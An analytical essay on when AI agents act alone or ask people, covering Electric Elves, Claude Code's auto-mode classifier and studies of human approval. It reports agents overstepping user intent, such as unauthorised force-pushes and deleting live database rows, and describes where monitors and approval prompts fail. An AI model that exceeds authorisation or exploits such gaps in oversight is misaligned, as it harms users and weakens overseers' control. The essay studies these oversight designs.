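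Counterintuitively, as the penalty for delaying a meeting rose, the agents first asked their users in more situations and then in fewer. An agent has most reason to ask when the penalty is moderate, because it can risk a mistake when the penalty is small and can be confident that it should not delay the meeting when the penalty is very large.

The presentation auctions did not need a decision process to work out when to transfer control. Conditions varied so little from week to week that one fixed plan for transferring it, waiting for the team leader and then deciding, suited every auction. The developers replaced the decision process with three lines of code. On the logs of three auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times, with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left under the old version and 26%, 20% and 23% under the new one.

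### Seven months in an office

Scerri and colleagues report that ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were rescheduled, counting regular meetings that did not take place because of travel. The agents usually made half or more of these changes autonomously, and the users made the rest. People sent each other very few emails about running late. None of the four early failures happened again after the new method was introduced.

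Users of the agents felt they had less privacy because a web page showed their locations, and some began arriving a minute or two early to keep their agent from treating them as late and delaying the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later article on the project's lessons, discusses privacy and office social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

Some users also wanted more control over when their agents acted alone, so the developers let them set constraints. For example, a user could forbid the agent to move meetings to lunchtime or to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The agent then had to avoid any step that might lead to a forbidden situation, however valuable it looked. It applied prohibitions first, then the user's requirements, and considered expected utility only after both. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same demand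 of language-model agents, arguing that a large enough benefit can outweigh authorisation if it is treated only as a penalty in the calculation. LookOut's adjustable utilities have this weakness, though its users could switch to a fully manual mode.

The agents still needed the calculation after users added constraints. The users' ten constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations in one version of the model, but many possible plans remained, and no single user was willing or able to supply all ten. For everything else, the agents relied on utilities that the designers had chosen. Small changes to these utilities made little difference near the values in use, but some other settings were much more sensitive, so another office could not safely copy the numbers.

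The agents also treated every user reply as correct. If someone asked for a 15-minute delay, the agent calculated as though they would arrive 15 minutes late. This overstates the value of asking. In the invented example, if a hurried user's answers were worth 6 instead of 10, asking and then acting would be worth 2, no more than acting at once.

The deployment is at most suggestive evidence that changing control works better than keeping it fixed. It had no control group, and its users included the people who built the system. The number of autonomous delays measures how often the agents acted but not whether they were right. The early failures disappeared in the new version, which is better evidence, but that version introduced explicit costs, planning ahead and a cap on delays at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the repeated transfers of control contributed.

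Scerri and colleagues also treated each decision in isolation, though they acknowledged that a user who is sent many questions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which several agents share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do work that does not depend on it. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the information first. But its question may delay a more urgent one from another agent, so no rule that scores each agent's question separately can always be optimal.

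Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, it cut the average cost by 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They still assume that the person's answers are correct and that the system already knows how likely a search is to succeed.

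## Claude Code: deciding action by action when a person must approve

Wang and colleagues' assumption that people answer correctly matters even more when an agent asks for permission, because a careless yes can let the agent destroy something. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission many times in an ordinary session unless the user told it not to.

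Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has done what the user asked. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. According to a model's analysis of the transcripts, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it.

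An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before an agent carries it out. The old default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative", required one for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This fits with people mostly deciding for themselves what to do, since a plan concerns what to do, while a prompt usually concerns a detail of how to do it.

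Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But many users were clearly tired of answering prompts. About 62% had either used a mode that skips the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Approval prompts belong at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but for someone who approves by reflex they work more like level 7, where the computer acts first and reports afterwards.

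### How auto mode divides the work

Users can choose how much Claude Code does without asking. Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read the project's files and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan, but normally not edit anything until the user approves it |
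| Auto | Carry out most actions, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user approved beforehand; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

In a terminal, the user can switch between most of these during a session with a keystroke, which makes Claude Code adaptable automation. Auto mode also lets the system move control, one action at a time. It handles each action in a fixed order:

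1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores any permission so broad that the agent could use it to run whatever it liked.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks the action.
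4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change either limit.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and force-pushing, which overwrites a shared record of a project's changes. The user's instructions can also change what it blocks. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks every push until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the reason for the ban no longer applies. Permission has to be more specific, so a user who wants to allow a force-push must also name the branch.

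These limits stated in conversation resemble the constraints that users of Electric Elves could set, but they are less reliable. The classifier rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A user who needs a guarantee that a limit will hold has to write it as a rule.

Auto mode began as a preview in March 2026, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Version 2.1.283, released before 4 November according to Anthropic's release notes, extended the default to every plan and every cloud provider for people working in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode, as do runs with no user present. People who had already chosen another mode keep it.

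### Catching dangerous commands

Anthropic tested how closely people read the prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

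The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Only six of the testers' refusals were for commands the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers also did worse where a second check was most needed, refusing 5% of the commands the classifier had missed and 15% of those it had blocked.

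Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

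The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It is less useful for judging how carefully developers protect their own work. The testers had no project to lose, so they had less reason to read closely, although knowing they were being assessed might have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favored a classifier with explicit rules against dangerous commands.

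Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the version released in March, reports results on harder cases. The company collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, one user's request to clean up a proposed set of changes did not authorise a force-push. Horvitz designed LookOut around the same uncertainty about the user's goal, which remains the main difficulty.

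On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that can clear the actions the first one flagged. The first check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would use up its twenty blocks in about 235 actions on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed overreaching actions in return for fewer needless blocks, based on the kind of judgement about how bad each error is that Horvitz's utilities make explicit.

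Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had requested the action.

Every session in the comparison had already triggered a review by Anthropic's safety systems and came from an account that had agreed to share its data, so these percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even if the modes are equally safe. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it and may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but would not be convincing alone.

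Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. In March it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. The advice to review changes personally is sound only if people read the prompts that remain. Users can write rules that require a prompt before particular commands, and a rare prompt about something important may well get more attention than the fiftieth routine one. The high rejection rate for plans suggests this, but Anthropic has not reported how carefully people answer prompts once auto mode has removed most of them.

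### Approving less and interrupting more

Users had been moving away from step-by-step approval well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

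Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the reasons for interrupting partly support it. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. Manual approval was the default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting they had wanted all along.

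A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that people interrupt at the right moments. Older research on automation gives some reason to doubt that they do, because people who only watch a process tend to lose track of it. A developer can at least run the code to see whether it works, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise.

The agent also stopped itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. This is adjustable autonomy as Scerri and colleagues used the term, because the agent hands over a decision it could have made. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

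According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode now works against this habit by nudging the agent to keep going without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them. This reduces interruptions. But while the classifier can stop a dangerous command, there is no reason for it to stop a harmless one that builds the wrong thing, so it is no substitute for those questions.

### When to pause a long task

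Such mistakes waste more time if the agent builds further work on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when an agent should pause so that the user can look for them. Their method covers a sequence of steps in which one error spoils everything after it, whereas Horvitz's handles one action at a time.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven were unhappy about checking the result only at the end. When something was wrong, people usually inspected each step from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

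Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next pause after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + T*(m − 1)]

C is the time the user needs to confirm the result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain a correction and R the time the agent needs to redo a step. The full version allows these times to vary from step to step. T* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, and the sum runs over every step m at which the first error could have occurred. The method works backwards from the final step to find the pauses that minimise the total expected time.

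For example, suppose a task has ten steps of ten seconds each and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks the work only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 90 seconds. If the agent pauses for a check after step 5, it has to redo four steps, which takes 40 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 9, the agent has to redo two steps either way. The pause then only saves the user from inspecting the first five steps again at the end, which may not make up for the time it took.

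The main experiment showed the same pattern. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with the calculated pauses and once with a single check at the end. The pauses cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

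The average saving in real use would probably be smaller, because every trial in this comparison contained an error. In a run without one, each extra pause takes up the person's time with no benefit. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and a more reliable agent would have many more error-free runs. The method allows for this by pausing less often as reliability rises, but the experiment did not test how much it would then save.

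The calculation also counts only time, so it treats deleting the wrong file as a step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting other consequences and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. The method also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they look at it. In the preliminary study, people told to check the results missed an error in five of 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers did far worse. If a person misses an error at a pause, the error remains and the method then treats every earlier step as correct.

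### What the agent knows about its user

Much of auto mode resembles earlier work. It returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, an event trigger like those in Aegis. It puts the user's rules before the classifier's judgement, as Electric Elves put users' constraints before expected utility. An agent that looks for a safer route after a block follows Horvitz's advice to attempt less when in doubt.

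Auto mode has no model of the user's attention. The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's written instructions. None of these shows whether the user is reading the prompts or has approved the last fifty by reflex. LookOut, by contrast, used the length of an email to estimate when its user would be ready for an offer of help.

The omission matters because asking is worthwhile only if the person is likely to answer well. A system that asked Anthropic's testers about every dangerous command would still have run 86% of them, so asking was only a little safer than acting without approval, and after 50 prompts it was hardly safer at all. The return to manual approval could have the same problem, since twenty blocks usually take a long session to accumulate. Still, someone in auto mode will have answered few prompts by then and may be less tired than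 the testers were.

Auto mode also does not estimate how soon a person will reply, whereas Electric Elves did. In runs with no user to ask, the March version stopped altogether once it reached the limit on blocked actions. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which avoids an endless wait but means no person decides whether to approve the action.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes the broader criticism that current agents can work out what to do and how, but not when to act, ask, wait or deliberately hold back. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It mainly concerns a personal assistant that follows its user around all day. The problem is harder for such an assistant than for a coding agent whose user starts every task, but a coding agent that runs for hours has to make a similar choice each time it could interrupt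 its user.

A simple alternative to modelling the user's attention is to let the user set the rule for when the computer steps in. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* with 66 people solving Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which shrank by a cent every second and by five cents for each move the computer made. One group asked for help by pressing a button. Another chose beforehand how long they could sit idle before the computer stepped in, and how many moves it should make. A third had no help.

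The two groups with help performed about equally well. People with the timer viewed the computer's help more positively, even though they waited an average of 7.3 seconds for it, compared with 4.7 seconds for people with the button. Both groups wasted fewer moves than people without help but got no further through the puzzles, and the timer group ended with less money than the unaided group.

This is modest evidence that people will accept a system taking the initiative if they have set the terms, since each group had 22 people and the computer always knew the shortest solution. An idle timer would also be harder to use with a coding agent. Every second cost money in the puzzle, so Luo and colleagues could reasonably assume that someone who had stopped moving was thinking. A developer who has stopped typing may be reading the agent's last change closely or may have left the desk.
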